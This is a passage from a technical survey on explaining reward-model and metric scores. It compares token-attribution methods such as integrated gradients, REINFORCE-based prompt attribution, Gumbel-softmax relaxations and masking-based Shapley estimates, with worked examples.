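The company can add up the numbers for the tokens in "What a wonderful question!" to get a first-order estimate of how replacing them all together would change the score. This estimate ignores interactions among the tokens, as well as curvature (how the slope changes between the real embedding and the null one). Taylor approximations are reliable over short distances, but the null embedding is far from the real one.

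### When the score has flattened out

Suppose the score is the probability that a judge answers True, and that it equals the sigmoid of a total s, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Two tokens in the reply each add 3 to s, and nothing else contributes. These tokens could stand for two sentences that each answer the customer's question. The score is 0.998 with both tokens (s = 6), 0.953 with one (s = 3), and 0.5 with neither (s = 0).

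Gradient times input multiplies each token's contribution to s by the slope at s = 6, which is σ(6)(1 − σ(6)), or about 0.0025. Each token contributed 3, so each gets 3 × 0.0025, or about 0.007.

Leave-one-out gives each token 0.998 − 0.953, or about 0.045.

Integrated gradients scales both tokens from zero to full strength and adds up the slopes along the way. The slope falls from 0.25 at the start to almost zero at the end. The score rises by 0.998 − 0.5 = 0.498 in total, and because the tokens are identical, each gets half, about 0.249. Shapley values would be the same here.

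The largest result is more than 30 times the smallest, but all of them are correct because each method measures something different. Gradient times input measures how the score responds to slight changes in the present reply, scaled up to the size of the token. The score is nearly flat around that reply, so a slightly weaker answer would barely lower it. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one sentence, which is small because the other sentence still answers the question. Integrated gradients divides up the whole gain in score over an empty reply, and most of that gain came from having an answer at all.

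A company that wants to shorten the reply needs the leave-one-out figure. Gradient times input underestimates it by a factor of six, because the slope at s = 6 is much flatter than the average slope between 3 and 6. The estimate is even further off for deleting both tokens, at 0.015 when the actual loss would be 0.498.

Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the verdict's probability, which does not solve this problem for a confident True because the slope of log σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), also about 0.0025 at s = 6. The log-odds would solve it in this example because they equal s, so every method would give each token exactly 3. A reward model normally has no sigmoid at the end, but its internal layers can flatten out too.

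Integrated gradients handles saturation, but it needs a forward and a backward pass at every step along its path. With 200 steps, it takes more compute than directly measuring every leave-one-out effect in a 200-token reply.

### What the null input changes

In the example, the null input added nothing to s. Suppose instead that the analyst replaces each token with an end-of-turn marker, and that a stray marker in the middle of a reply lowers s by 1. The reply itself hasn't changed, but every importance score has:

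| Method | Null input adds 0 | Null input adds −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times the difference from the null input | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.045 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.249 | 0.439 |

In the right-hand column, part of each token's importance is simply credit for not being a misplaced marker.

Wu and colleagues tested the choice of null input with a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning. They divided each step's reward among its tokens according to the tokens' estimated influence, trained a model on these token rewards, and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The padding token did best, at 53.8 per cent, followed by the average embedding of the vocabulary at 52.5, the zero embedding at 51.4, and the end-of-turn marker at 50.3. Giving every token in a step the same reward reached 50.6, slightly better than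 attribution with the end-of-turn marker.

Their explanation is that the marker signals a finished response, which is closely tied to what the reward model evaluates. Zero and average embeddings carry no such signal, but the model never saw them in training. The padding token is a real token that rarely appears inside a response. This explanation seems plausible, but accuracy after training is indirect evidence. It doesn't show whether the first-order estimates were close to the true effects of replacing tokens, and differences of about one point could partly be noise. Other work commonly uses zero embeddings. Zhang and colleagues use them for simplicity, and Sundararajan and colleagues used them for their translation system, except at the start and end markers.

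Rewriting the reply also avoids null inputs. Jiang and colleagues start with two replies to the same prompt, one of which the reward model prefers. They instruct GPT-4o to make the preferred reply worse or the rejected one better on each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, clarity or harmlessness, and record whether the preference flips. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred reply vague lowers its reward, but it still beats the other reply. Making it encourage cheating flips the preference. The method needs no gradient, and the rewritten replies are all normal sentences, unlike replies with words removed. However, it explains the preference by attributes and doesn't score each word.

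### Explaining translation metrics

Most early work on explaining metrics was about machine translation, where people had already marked the errors in many translated sentences. Researchers could therefore check whether the words a metric penalized were the ones people had marked.

Researchers first borrowed methods from classification. *BMX* (2022) applied leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP to metrics for generated text. The SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, which *BMX* calculated exactly only for sentences of up to seven tokens. *The Inside Story* (2023) tested similarity to the reference, attention weights, and the length of the gradient vector. The gradient's length shows how sensitive the score is to a word, but it is never negative, so it cannot separate helpful words from harmful ones.

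Leiter et al. (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, give a small example of how such explanations can mislead. The reference is "I have a dog." and the translation is "I have a cat.", which BLEURT scores at 0.113. They calculated exact Shapley values for the translation's words, using an empty string for each missing word. BLEURT scores an empty translation at −1.859, so the values add up to the difference, 1.972. The largest value went to "cat", the only wrong word.

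The result makes sense if "cat" is compared with having no word there, since a sentence with the wrong animal is presumably closer to the reference than "I have a." would be. Someone looking for errors wants to compare "cat" with the right word, and replacing it with "dog" would almost certainly raise the score. Leiter and colleagues also calculated the values while allowing words to be removed from both sentences. This calculation started from a pair of empty sentences, which match perfectly and score about 1.5. Most of the words then got negative importance, even though the sentences and their final score of 0.113 were the same as before.

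*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (2021) had found the same problem on a larger scale when it tested whether attributions for TransQuest's sentence scores could locate translation errors. Leiter and colleagues report that LIME did worse than integrated gradients, attention and a method that adds noise inside the network, with the explanation that deleting a wrong word does not make a sentence correct. Integrated gradients performed nearly as well as a model trained to label wrong words. The attributions were more informative in the later layers of the network, where wrong words received higher scores. In one case, the errors "You" and "Pilate" stood out, along with "Evald" and "Pille", the mistranslated names in the original.

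*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) turned this test into a competition. Participants had to rate translations without a reference and give each word an importance score, and the organizers compared the word scores with errors that people had marked. Three of the seven systems had learned from word-level error labels, which came from human annotations for two of them and synthetic data for the third. One of the two best systems scaled attention weights by the size of the vectors they act on, and the other learned to attend to the words that affect standard metrics.

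Matching human error marks tests an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it looks right to people, but does not establish that the marked words caused the metric's score. Leiter and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple entry. They translated each source sentence with another system, treated the result as a reference, scored the competition's translation against it with METEOR (an older metric based mainly on word matching), and calculated Shapley values for the words.

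This entry located errors better than the organizers' baseline, which used LIME to explain TransQuest, in all four language pairs. For Romanian to English, it ranked a wrong word above a right one 83 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the baseline. But TransQuest was much better at rating whole sentences in that pair. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.90, against 0.70 for METEOR. The results for Estonian to English followed the same pattern, while METEOR did better at both tasks in the other two pairs. The entries differed in both metric and attribution method, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. It does show that a metric can score sentences well while its explanations locate errors poorly.

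Word highlights also have limits that no attribution method can remove. If a translation leaves something out, there is no word to mark. A right-or-wrong label gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a reversed meaning. It is also unclear what to highlight when explaining a perfect translation.

### Metrics that mark the errors themselves

Newer translation metrics often skip attribution and output the errors directly. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two Google Translate systems, one of which, GemSpanEval, is a version of the Gemma 3 27B language model trained for this task. For each error, it returns the wrong passage, its severity and its category, and it can also point to source text that the translation omitted. Locating the passage in the text takes some care, because 21 per cent of the marked errors in one English–German dataset consisted of words that occurred more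 than once.

When a metric calculates its score from such a list, the list fully explains the score, so no gradient is needed. Human evaluators use a scheme like this called MQM, which calculates a sentence's score from the number and severity of its marked errors. But if one model produces the score and another lists the errors, as with MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval, the list is a separate assessment of the translation and does not explain the first model's score.

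The lists are still far from complete. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that two automatic systems, XCOMET-XXL and a GPT-4o prompt called GEMBA-MQM, covered only 33 to 44 per cent of the errors that highly skilled professional translators had marked in a careful annotation. Human annotators using an established protocol covered only 52 per cent, and the assessors for WMT, the main annual machine-translation competition, covered 21 per cent. These figures don't count false alarms, so a system that marked every word would cover 100 per cent. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) describes the balance between missed errors and false alarms as a persistent challenge.

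Error lists suit translation because the source sentence limits what a correct output can say. They suit the travel company's reply less well. Its opening, "What a wonderful question!", contains no error, and a useful example the reply left out has no location in the text. A gradient from a reward model can assign a number to the opening, but not to the missing example.

### The generator plays no part

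The main objection to this approach is that, like any attribution over the response, it explains how the metric responds to the text but not how the generator produced it. The importance values also reflect any bias in the metric. If a reward model gives higher scores to long replies, padding gets positive importance, and the attribution still correctly describes that reward model.

The company's instructions are also absent. Including the system prompt in the grader's input gives them gradients but doesn't solve the problem. A negative number on "keep replies short" would mean that the instruction lowered the grader's score for this reply, not that it caused the generator to write a worse one.

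This doesn't matter for some purposes. Someone editing a single reply only needs to know which words to change, and someone auditing a grader wants to study the grader. Training can use the numbers too, because it adjusts the probabilities of the reply's own tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reward-model gradients this way, as do Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. But to learn which instruction to rewrite, the company would have to trace the score back through the sampled words to the prompt that produced them.

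## Tracing the score back through generated text to the prompt

If the travel company has the weights of both the generator and the grader, it can calculate a gradient from the grade back to the reply's embeddings, and another from the generator's probabilities back to the prompt's embeddings. An ordinary gradient can't connect the two, because the reply's words are randomly sampled from those probabilities and it can't pass through the sampling step.

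At one point in the reply, the generator gives "can" a probability of 0.62 and "may" 0.38, and it draws "can". A tiny change to the embeddings of "be friendly" might raise the 0.62 to 0.6201, but the word is still "can", so the grade stays the same. If we draw again with the same random number, the word changes only when a probability crosses the threshold set by that number. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it was for a judge's written grade. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes such a path from input to score as "blocked" by the random variable.

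### The mean score has a gradient

The probabilities themselves do change smoothly, so the way around the problem is to explain the mean score of all the replies the prompt might produce:

J(x) = E[M(y)] = Σ P(y | x) · M(y), summed over all possible replies y

This is the mean score V(x) from earlier, now treated as a function of the prompt's embeddings. The grade of any particular reply is a fixed number, and only the probabilities depend on the prompt, so

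∇J(x) = Σ M(y) · ∇P(y | x)

Nobody can calculate this sum, because it covers every text the generator could write. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P = P · ∇log P, and substituting that turns the sum into an average:

∇J(x) = Σ P(y | x) · M(y) · ∇log P(y | x) = E[M(y) · ∇log P(y | x)]

The company can estimate an average by sampling. It generates some replies, grades each one, multiplies the grade by the gradient of that reply's log-probability, and averages the products. Statisticians call this the score-function or likelihood-ratio estimator. In machine learning it is better known as REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Williams. (The "score" in "score function" is a statistical term for ∇log P and has nothing to do with the grade.)

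To get from the gradient to the importance of a prompt token, we can use the same first-order approximation as before, with x∅ as the null embedding:

I(i) ≈ E[M(y) · gᵢ(y)], where gᵢ(y) = ∇ᵢlog P(y | x) · (xᵢ − x∅)

The term gᵢ(y) is a first-order version of the token's importance on the likelihood view. Its average over all replies is zero, because the replies' probabilities must add up to 1, so no instruction can make every reply more likely. A token therefore gets positive importance only if the replies it makes more likely have better grades than the others. "Be friendly" was the most important instruction on the likelihood view because it made "What a wonderful question!" likely. Here the same effect lowers its importance, because replies with that opening get lower grades.

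The formula also accounts for indirect influence. A prompt word may affect only the first sentence of a reply, which then shapes everything after it. Such chains are common, since a generator relies heavily on its own earlier words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used integrated gradients to explain individual tokens in a model's answers to 120 questions. The answer's earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the importance and the question 25 per cent. The score-function gradient holds those earlier tokens fixed when it differentiates each later one, but it still captures the prompt's influence on them because it multiplies the gradient for the first sentence by the grade of the whole reply, including whatever that sentence led to.

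### Any grader will do

The grade enters the formula only as a number, so nobody has to differentiate the grader. It can be a word count, a commercial judge that returns "7", or a person. Schulman and colleagues point out that the estimator works even when the score is a discontinuous function of the sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists preference models, unit tests, mathematical verifiers and rule-based scores as possible sources of the number. Existing human ratings of replies would also work, provided the company knows which prompt and model produced each reply.

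The method requires the gradient of the generator's log-probability, and therefore the generator's weights. The differentiable-metric view instead required the grader's weights and ignored the generator.

The formula must also use the probability the generator sampled from, and that probability must vary continuously with the prompt. Temperature is not a problem because it only rescales the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Top-p sampling is a problem because a small change in the prompt can push a token out of the permitted set, making its probability drop abruptly to zero. Greedy decoding has no useful gradient of this kind.

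If the grader reads the prompt as well as the reply, a second term appears:

∇J(x) = E[M(x, y) · ∇log P(y | x) + ∇ₓM(x, y)]

The new term measures how the prompt affects the score the grader gives a particular text, and computing it requires a differentiable grader. The term is normally absent when people train a model with REINFORCE, because they differentiate with respect to the model's parameters and usually assume, as *REAL* (2026) states explicitly, that the reward does not depend on those parameters. In prompt attribution, we differentiate with respect to the prompt, which the grader may well take as input. The company can remove the term by giving the grader a fixed copy of the original prompt.

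### How much noise the estimate contains

A small example shows both that the estimator is right on average and that it can be useless in practice. Suppose the generator can write only two replies. It writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the grades are 1 for A and 0 for B. The probability of A is the sigmoid of a single logit s, so the mean grade is σ(s) = 0.7, and its derivative is

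dJ/ds = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

We can estimate this from one sampled reply. The derivative of log P(A) with respect to s is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and that of log P(B) is −0.7. If the generator writes A, the estimate is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If it writes B, the estimate is 0 × (−0.7) = 0. The average estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which matches the exact value, and the variance is about 0.019.

If we add 10 to both grades, A is still one point better than B, but the estimate becomes 11 × 0.3 = 3.3 for A and 10 × (−0.7) = −7 for B. The mean is still 0.21, while the variance rises to about 22. To get the standard error down to a tenth of the true value, the company would need about 43 replies with the original grades and about 50,000 with the new ones.

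The remedy is to subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every grade:

∇J(x) = E[(M(y) − b) · ∇log P(y | x)]

The answer stays correct because ∇log P averages to zero, so b times ∇log P does too. The obvious choice for b is the mean grade, which is 10.7 here.

| Grades used | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 11 and 10 | 3.3 | −7 | 0.21 | 22.3 |
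| 11 and 10, minus 10.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.034 |

The mean isn't quite the best baseline. Subtracting 10.3 would give exactly 0.21 from either reply, with no variance, but only because there are two replies and one logit. In real cases, the mean removes most of the avoidable noise and is easy to calculate.

*iGRPO* (2026) states that the baseline must not depend on the sampled tokens. If the company averages the grades of n replies and subtracts that average from each, each reply contributes to its own baseline, which shrinks the estimates by a factor of 1 − 1/n. This hardly matters for ranking instructions, because all the estimates shrink equally. Subtracting the average grade of the other n − 1 replies avoids the problem.

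Baselines don't remove the noise that comes from length. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a 200-token reply has 200 of them. Most of those tokens probably had no bearing on the grade, but the formula multiplies each token's gradient by the full grade and relies on averaging to cancel the irrelevant ones. If the grader marks each paragraph separately, the company can reduce this noise by multiplying each token's gradient by only the grades of its own paragraph and later ones, since a token can't affect earlier paragraphs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that the terms for earlier rewards average to zero, so dropping them introduces no bias.

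The gradient is noisy, but it gives the company an estimate for every token in the prompt from the same replies. With 50 replies per version, leave-one-out on a 500-token prompt takes 25,050 replies, while the gradient takes 50, or however many it needs for its estimates to stabilize.

### An instruction that already works gets almost no credit

Another problem, which more sampling can't fix, is that the gradient describes only tiny changes around the present prompt. It works badly for the instruction "Never promise a refund". As before, replies that promise a refund get a 2 and the rest get a 7. Suppose that 40 per cent of replies would promise one without the instruction, but only one in 1,000 does with it. Deleting the instruction would then lower the mean grade by almost two points.

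The slope of the mean grade with respect to the log-odds of a refund promise is −5 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about −0.005. Deleting the instruction raises those log-odds by about 6.5, so the first-order estimate of the loss is about 0.03 points, which is some 60 times too small. In a sample of 50 replies, there is a 95 per cent chance that none promises a refund. In that case they all get a 7, and the estimate is exactly zero after subtracting the average.

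This is the saturation problem again, and integrated gradients would in principle solve it. But each step along the path needs its own replies, generated from a prompt whose embeddings blend the instruction with a null input. With 50 replies at each of 100 steps, the method would need 5,000 replies. Deleting the instruction and grading 50 new replies would directly measure how much the score drops.

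### Replacing the draw with something smooth

The score-function gradient does not use the grader's internal workings. If the grader is differentiable, this wastes information, because the grader's gradient shows which changes to the reply would raise the score. Researchers have therefore tried to pass the gradient through the sampling step by replacing that step with a smooth approximation, called a continuous relaxation.

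The simplest relaxation skips the draw. At each position t, the generator has a probability pₜ(v) for every token v. Instead of choosing one token, we give the metric the average of all their embeddings, weighted by probability:

ēₜ = Σ pₜ(v) · e(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here e(v) is the metric's embedding of token v. This expected embedding varies smoothly with the probabilities, so we can compute gradients from the score back to the generator by the chain rule.

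The Gumbel-softmax keeps some randomness. Jang, Gu and Poole introduced it in 2017, as did Maddison, Mnih and Teh, who called it the Concrete distribution. It relies on the fact that one can draw from a set of probabilities by adding a certain kind of random noise to each logit and taking the largest result. The noise is g = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Taking the largest has no gradient, so the method uses a softmax instead:

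ỹ(v) = exp((s(v) + g(v)) / τ) / Σ exp((s(w) + g(w)) / τ), summed over every token w

The result is a set of weights on the tokens, and the metric receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The temperature τ is separate from the generator's sampling temperature. At a low τ, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the input resembles real text, but the gradients become unstable. At a high τ, the gradients are smoother, but the input mixes the embeddings of many tokens.

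The straight-through estimator, which goes back to Bengio, Léonard and Courville in 2013, gives the metric a real token but calculates the gradient as if the input had been the smooth mixture. It is often combined with the Gumbel-softmax.

All of these methods are biased, so they can give the wrong answer even with unlimited samples. Suppose again that there are two replies, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Their embeddings are single numbers, +1 for A and −1 for B, and the metric is the square of the embedding. Both replies score 1, so changing their probabilities can't affect the mean score and the true derivative is zero. The expected embedding is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a score of 0.16 and a derivative with respect to the logit of 0.336. The straight-through estimator, without Gumbel noise, gives 0.84 when the draw is A and −0.84 when it is B, which also averages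 0.336. Both methods would therefore wrongly indicate that making A more likely raises the mean score.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) measures one of these errors as the distance from the mixed embedding to the nearest real token. A reward model is trained only on real tokens, so its output becomes less reliable as that distance grows. The other error is the distance between the mixture and the token drawn. It affects the straight-through estimator, which evaluates the reward at one point and applies the gradient at another. Both errors tend to grow when the generator gives several tokens similar probabilities.

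Tejaswi and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in tokens in parallel. They used each type of gradient to steer generation towards a higher reward. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the straight-through method reached a higher top reward than expected embeddings on all three of their benchmarks. At 0.7, expected embeddings did better on all three. Their own method blends the two inputs, with more weight on the real token where the model is less certain. It had the highest top reward in five of these six comparisons. When they took more than four gradient steps at a time, however, the scores from a separate judging model collapsed, so a higher reward does not always mean a better reply.

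### What training with relaxed samples has shown

Relaxations require the generator and the metric to share a vocabulary, because the average embedding pairs each of the generator's probabilities with the metric's embedding of the same token. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) therefore gave its translation models the vocabulary of the language model behind BERTScore, and *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used the same architecture for the generator and the reward model. Tejaswi and colleagues instead set the embedding to zero for tokens that the reward model lacks, and their method still raised the reward when the vocabularies overlapped by only 45 or 55 per cent. This workaround would be riskier for attribution, because an instruction that affects the score through the missing tokens would look unimportant.

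*BERTTune* used BERTScore directly as the training objective. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues started with trained translation models for four language pairs and compared expected embeddings, a sparser version of them, and the Gumbel-softmax. The Gumbel-softmax usually did best. For German to English, it raised BERTScore from 77.56 to 78.32 and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, from 33.61 to 33.97. The gains for English to Spanish were negligible. On the German–English validation data, the improvement peaked in the second pass through the training set and had disappeared by the fourth.

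These models were trained with teacher forcing, a common shortcut that gives each position the previous words of the reference translation. The gradient therefore never had to pass through a chain of the model's own words. An open-ended reply has no reference, so each relaxed token has to go back into the generator as input for the next.

Nel does this for up to 64 tokens. The task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, with Qwen3-4B as the generator and a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Training with the Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimator together reached a reward of 0.763 on test data, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, 0.510 for PPO (a more elaborate policy-gradient method) and 0.590 for the plain Gumbel-softmax. Nel also reports that the combined method's gradient varied far less than REINFORCE's, with a standard deviation of 0.003 against 0.050.

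The result comes from one task and 250 training steps. The winning model also moved much further from its starting point than the REINFORCE model did, so the difference in reward may partly reflect how strongly each method changed the model. The low spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because a biased estimator can return nearly the same wrong number every time, and standard deviations are hard to compare unless the gradients are of similar size. A rough direction is often good enough for training, where one can check afterwards whether the reward went up, but an attribution reports the estimate itself, so any error in the estimate is an error in the result.

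Other papers use the same methods to compute gradients that adjust a model's parameters. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) uses the Gumbel-softmax to train agents that invent a language of symbols, and *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) passes the reward for intelligible speech back through a speech generator's sound tokens.

### Has anyone applied this to prompts?

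No published work appears to use the score-function gradient or a relaxation to divide an expected score among the words of a prompt. The closest work takes the gradient with respect to vectors inside or beside the model's input and uses it to improve an answer. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) applies REINFORCE to the hidden vectors from which a model decodes the first part of its answer, repeatedly shifting them towards a higher reward. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) does something similar with extra vectors placed next to the prompt's embeddings, using the model's own confidence as the reward. *GradCuit* (2026) starts from the same expected-reward objective, also to improve reasoning rather than explain it.

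Attribution research has mostly kept the reply fixed. Nguyen lists the settings in which people attribute language model outputs, and in every one the target is a probability of given text. Nguyen treats generating a new reply as a different question. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for attributing generated text, also generates the output first and then computes attributions for those fixed tokens.

The missing step is small because *Inseq* accepts custom targets. A researcher could multiply the log-probability of each reply by its grade minus the average grade, attribute the result to the prompt, and repeat this over many sampled replies. Nobody seems to have tested how well the resulting numbers predict the effect of deleting an instruction, or how many replies it takes for them to stabilize.

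## Changing the prompt and scoring the new outputs

The travel company can test how the instruction "be friendly" affects grades by deleting it from the prompt, generating new replies to the same customer questions, and grading them. The instruction's importance is the mean grade with it minus the mean grade without it. The target here is V(x), the mean score of the replies that prompt x produces, and the company measures changes in it directly.

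The company only has to send prompts and receive text, so the method works with a commercial generator and any grader. Deleting "never promise a refund" also shows that the instruction matters, whereas a gradient gives it almost no credit because it already works. Most importantly, the method measures the effect of an edit the company might really make, which likelihoods and gradients can at best predict.

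However, the method explains a prompt's average score, not why a particular reply got a 7. It also needs many replies, because two scores can differ by chance.

### Masking one word at a time

Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, gave an early version of this method for system prompts. They replaced one word at a time with an underscore, then generated three completions each from the original prompt and every masked prompt at temperature 1. They scored each completion on its word count, its Flesch reading ease (a formula based on word and sentence length), and its topic similarity (the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the completion and of a topic's name).

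The importance of word k is the average distance between the scores with and without it:

w(k) = average of | f(y) − f(yₖ) | over all completions and user inputs

Here f is the score, y is a completion from the original prompt, and yₖ is one from the prompt with word k masked.

Nobody knows the true importance of a word in a system prompt, so Hackmann and colleagues added instructions with a predictable effect. They put each instruction at the end of short prompts such as "You are a surgeon". Adding "Give a detailed answer" should increase the word count, and adding "Prefer technical terms" should make the text harder to read. They used a third suffix to tell the model to focus on how a named company could help. They then compared the effect of the whole suffix with the highest importance of any single word in it. These two figures correlated positively for every combination of dataset, model,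 suffix and score. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, but there were too few results for Llama2-13B to be certain about that model.

The highest word importance was usually larger than the effect of the whole suffix, but "Respond in the form of a long story" lengthened GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by more than any single word's importance would suggest. This is probably because "long" and "story" each still lengthen the answer when the other is masked, which is the usual problem with testing one word at a time. Hackmann and colleagues also think that both words add length, but they think the model needs the full suffix. If it needed both words, masking either one would remove the whole effect.

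### What a word with no effect scores

The absolute value in the formula causes a more basic problem. Suppose that masking a word changes nothing, and that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The two completions in each pair are still independent draws, so their difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 σ. The mean absolute value of such a difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

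w(k) = √2 · √(2/π) · σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

An inert word therefore gets an importance of 1.13 standard deviations. More completions make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to zero, because the formula takes the absolute value of each pair's difference before averaging.

If reply length has a standard deviation of 30 words, a word that has no effect on length gets an importance of 34 words. A word that lengthens replies by 15 words gets 36, and one that lengthens them by 30 gets 42. Three completions are too few to distinguish the word with no effect from the one that adds 15 words.

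This also weakens the planted-suffix test. With three completions per prompt, the highest importance among four inert words would average about 1.6σ, while an inert suffix measured the same way would average 1.13σ. The highest word importance would therefore usually exceed the suffix's effect even if no word had any effect. Some of the positive correlation could also come from σ, since prompts with more variable replies get larger absolute differences on both measures. The suffixes probably had real effects, especially on length, but the test can't show how much of each word's score was noise.

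Averaging the three scores for each prompt before taking the absolute difference would lower the floor to 0.65σ, and more completions would lower it further. Comparing two separate batches of completions for the unchanged prompt is another way to measure the floor.

### Keeping the sign

Without the absolute value, the differences for an inert word average to zero. With n replies per prompt, the standard error of the average difference is σ√(2/n), so 50 replies per prompt would reduce it to 6 words in the example above. The sign of the average difference also shows whether the word raises or lowers the score.

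*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimization, reports signed score changes for whole segments of its optimized prompts. On average over five datasets, removing the description of the model's role lowered the score by 0.029, and removing the response format lowered it by 0.035. For the task and context segments, the study restored the original wording instead of deleting the text, which tests whether the rewriting helped. Restoring it also lowered the average score.

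Signed differences can cancel across inputs. Suppose "keep replies short" raises the grade by 1 for simple questions and lowers it by 1 for complicated ones. If the company gets equal numbers of each, the mean effect is zero, even though the instruction changes the grade for every customer. Averaging the signed differences for each question separately, then squaring each average, prevents this cancellation. Let D be the average for one question, with n replies per prompt and a variance of σ² in the grades for each prompt. The expected value of D² is the squared effect plus 2σ²/n, so subtracting 2σ²/n gives an estimate that averages to zero for an instruction with no effect and to a positive number for one that helps some customers and hurts others.

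Both prompts should be tested on the same questions. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 2 between questions and 1 between replies to the same question. If each prompt gets different questions, the difference between a grade from one prompt and a grade from the other has a variance of 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. With the same questions, the variance is 2 × 1 = 2, so the company needs a fifth as many replies for the same precision, provided the instruction affects all questions equally. Li and colleagues use this kind of pairing in their study of skill files, testing all the partial documents along one order on the same small set of tasks.

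Sometimes a user wants to know how often a model produces a certain kind of output, such as a toxic reply. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) pass each output to a classifier and search for parts of the prompt that change the result when masked. The result can also change when the same prompt is run twice, so they propose looking at the probability that an output has a characteristic instead of looking at a single output. They applied the method to political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. The explanation is a set of words, so it can include words that matter only in combination.

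An example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows how removal can mislead. The prompt contained a puzzle about workers' productivity, a request to convert the units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. The model ignored that last instruction and answered 1 in all five samples. Deleting the instruction changed none of the answers, and deleting the unit conversion changed all five. Deleting the size of the puzzle and the workers' rates changed only one, because the model mostly guessed 1 when it had nothing to calculate, so the numbers the solution depends on looked almost irrelevant. Such coincidences are more likely with grades, because very different replies can all get a 7. Five samples are also very few, since seeing no changes in five is compatible with a true rate of change of up to 45 per cent.

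### Shapley values when the replies are random

Shapley values can reveal redundant instructions because calculating them also involves removing several parts of the prompt at once. Naudot and colleagues examine which guarantees of Shapley values still hold when the outputs are random.

For the two instructions in the earlier example, the Shapley values are

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

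φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(A)]

When we add these, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the total gain, v(A, B) − v(∅). But if a program generates new replies whenever it needs a value, the two copies of v(A) will differ. If the mean grade is 3.4 in the first line and 2.8 in the second, the total will be 0.3 too high. Naudot and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the sum rule is not guaranteed to hold in a given run. It still holds on average over many runs, because both copies have the same expected value, and generating more replies per prompt makes the discrepancy smaller.

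The rule holds again if the program caches the first result for each set of parts and reuses it, because the cancellation is then exact. Caching also cuts the number of evaluations for n parts from n · 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten parts.

Storing the values does not make them more accurate, however. Suppose the true mean for B alone is 7 but the stored one happens to be 8. A then gets −2 instead of −1.5, and B gets +3 instead of +2.5. Both are wrong by half a point, yet they still add up to exactly 1. The rule that a part with no effect gets zero applies only if the measured values with and without the part are identical, which almost never happens with random grades. Naudot and colleagues state this condition explicitly and warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

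Even 2ⁿ evaluations are too many for a long prompt, so they also test a sliding window. This method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts while keeping the rest of the prompt in place, then averages each part's values over all windows that include it. A window of one part is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as wide as the prompt gives the full Shapley value.

Naudot and colleagues use a counterexample to show that this breaks the sum rule, along with the rule that interchangeable parts get equal values. There are four parts. The set {a, b} is worth 1, {b, c} is worth 1, all four together are worth 2, and every other set is worth 0, so a and c are interchangeable. With a window of two, the algorithm gives 1 to a, 1 to b, ¾ to c and ½ to d. The total is 3.25 instead of 2, and a gets more than c. (The published calculation gives ½, ½, ¼ and 0 because it leaves out the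 parts outside the window, which the algorithm keeps. The conclusion is the same.)

GPT-4.1 mini diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms at a temperature of 0.2. Naudot and colleagues treated the uncached Shapley values as the standard and measured how similar the other methods' scores were to them. The cached version was the most consistent across different numbers of symptoms, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three was in between. Computing time grew exponentially for both full Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods. The standard was a noisy estimate, though the low temperature kept the noise small. Outputs were also scored by their similarity to the original answer, and grades for three paragraphs of advice would probably vary much more.

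### Fitting a regression to many prompts

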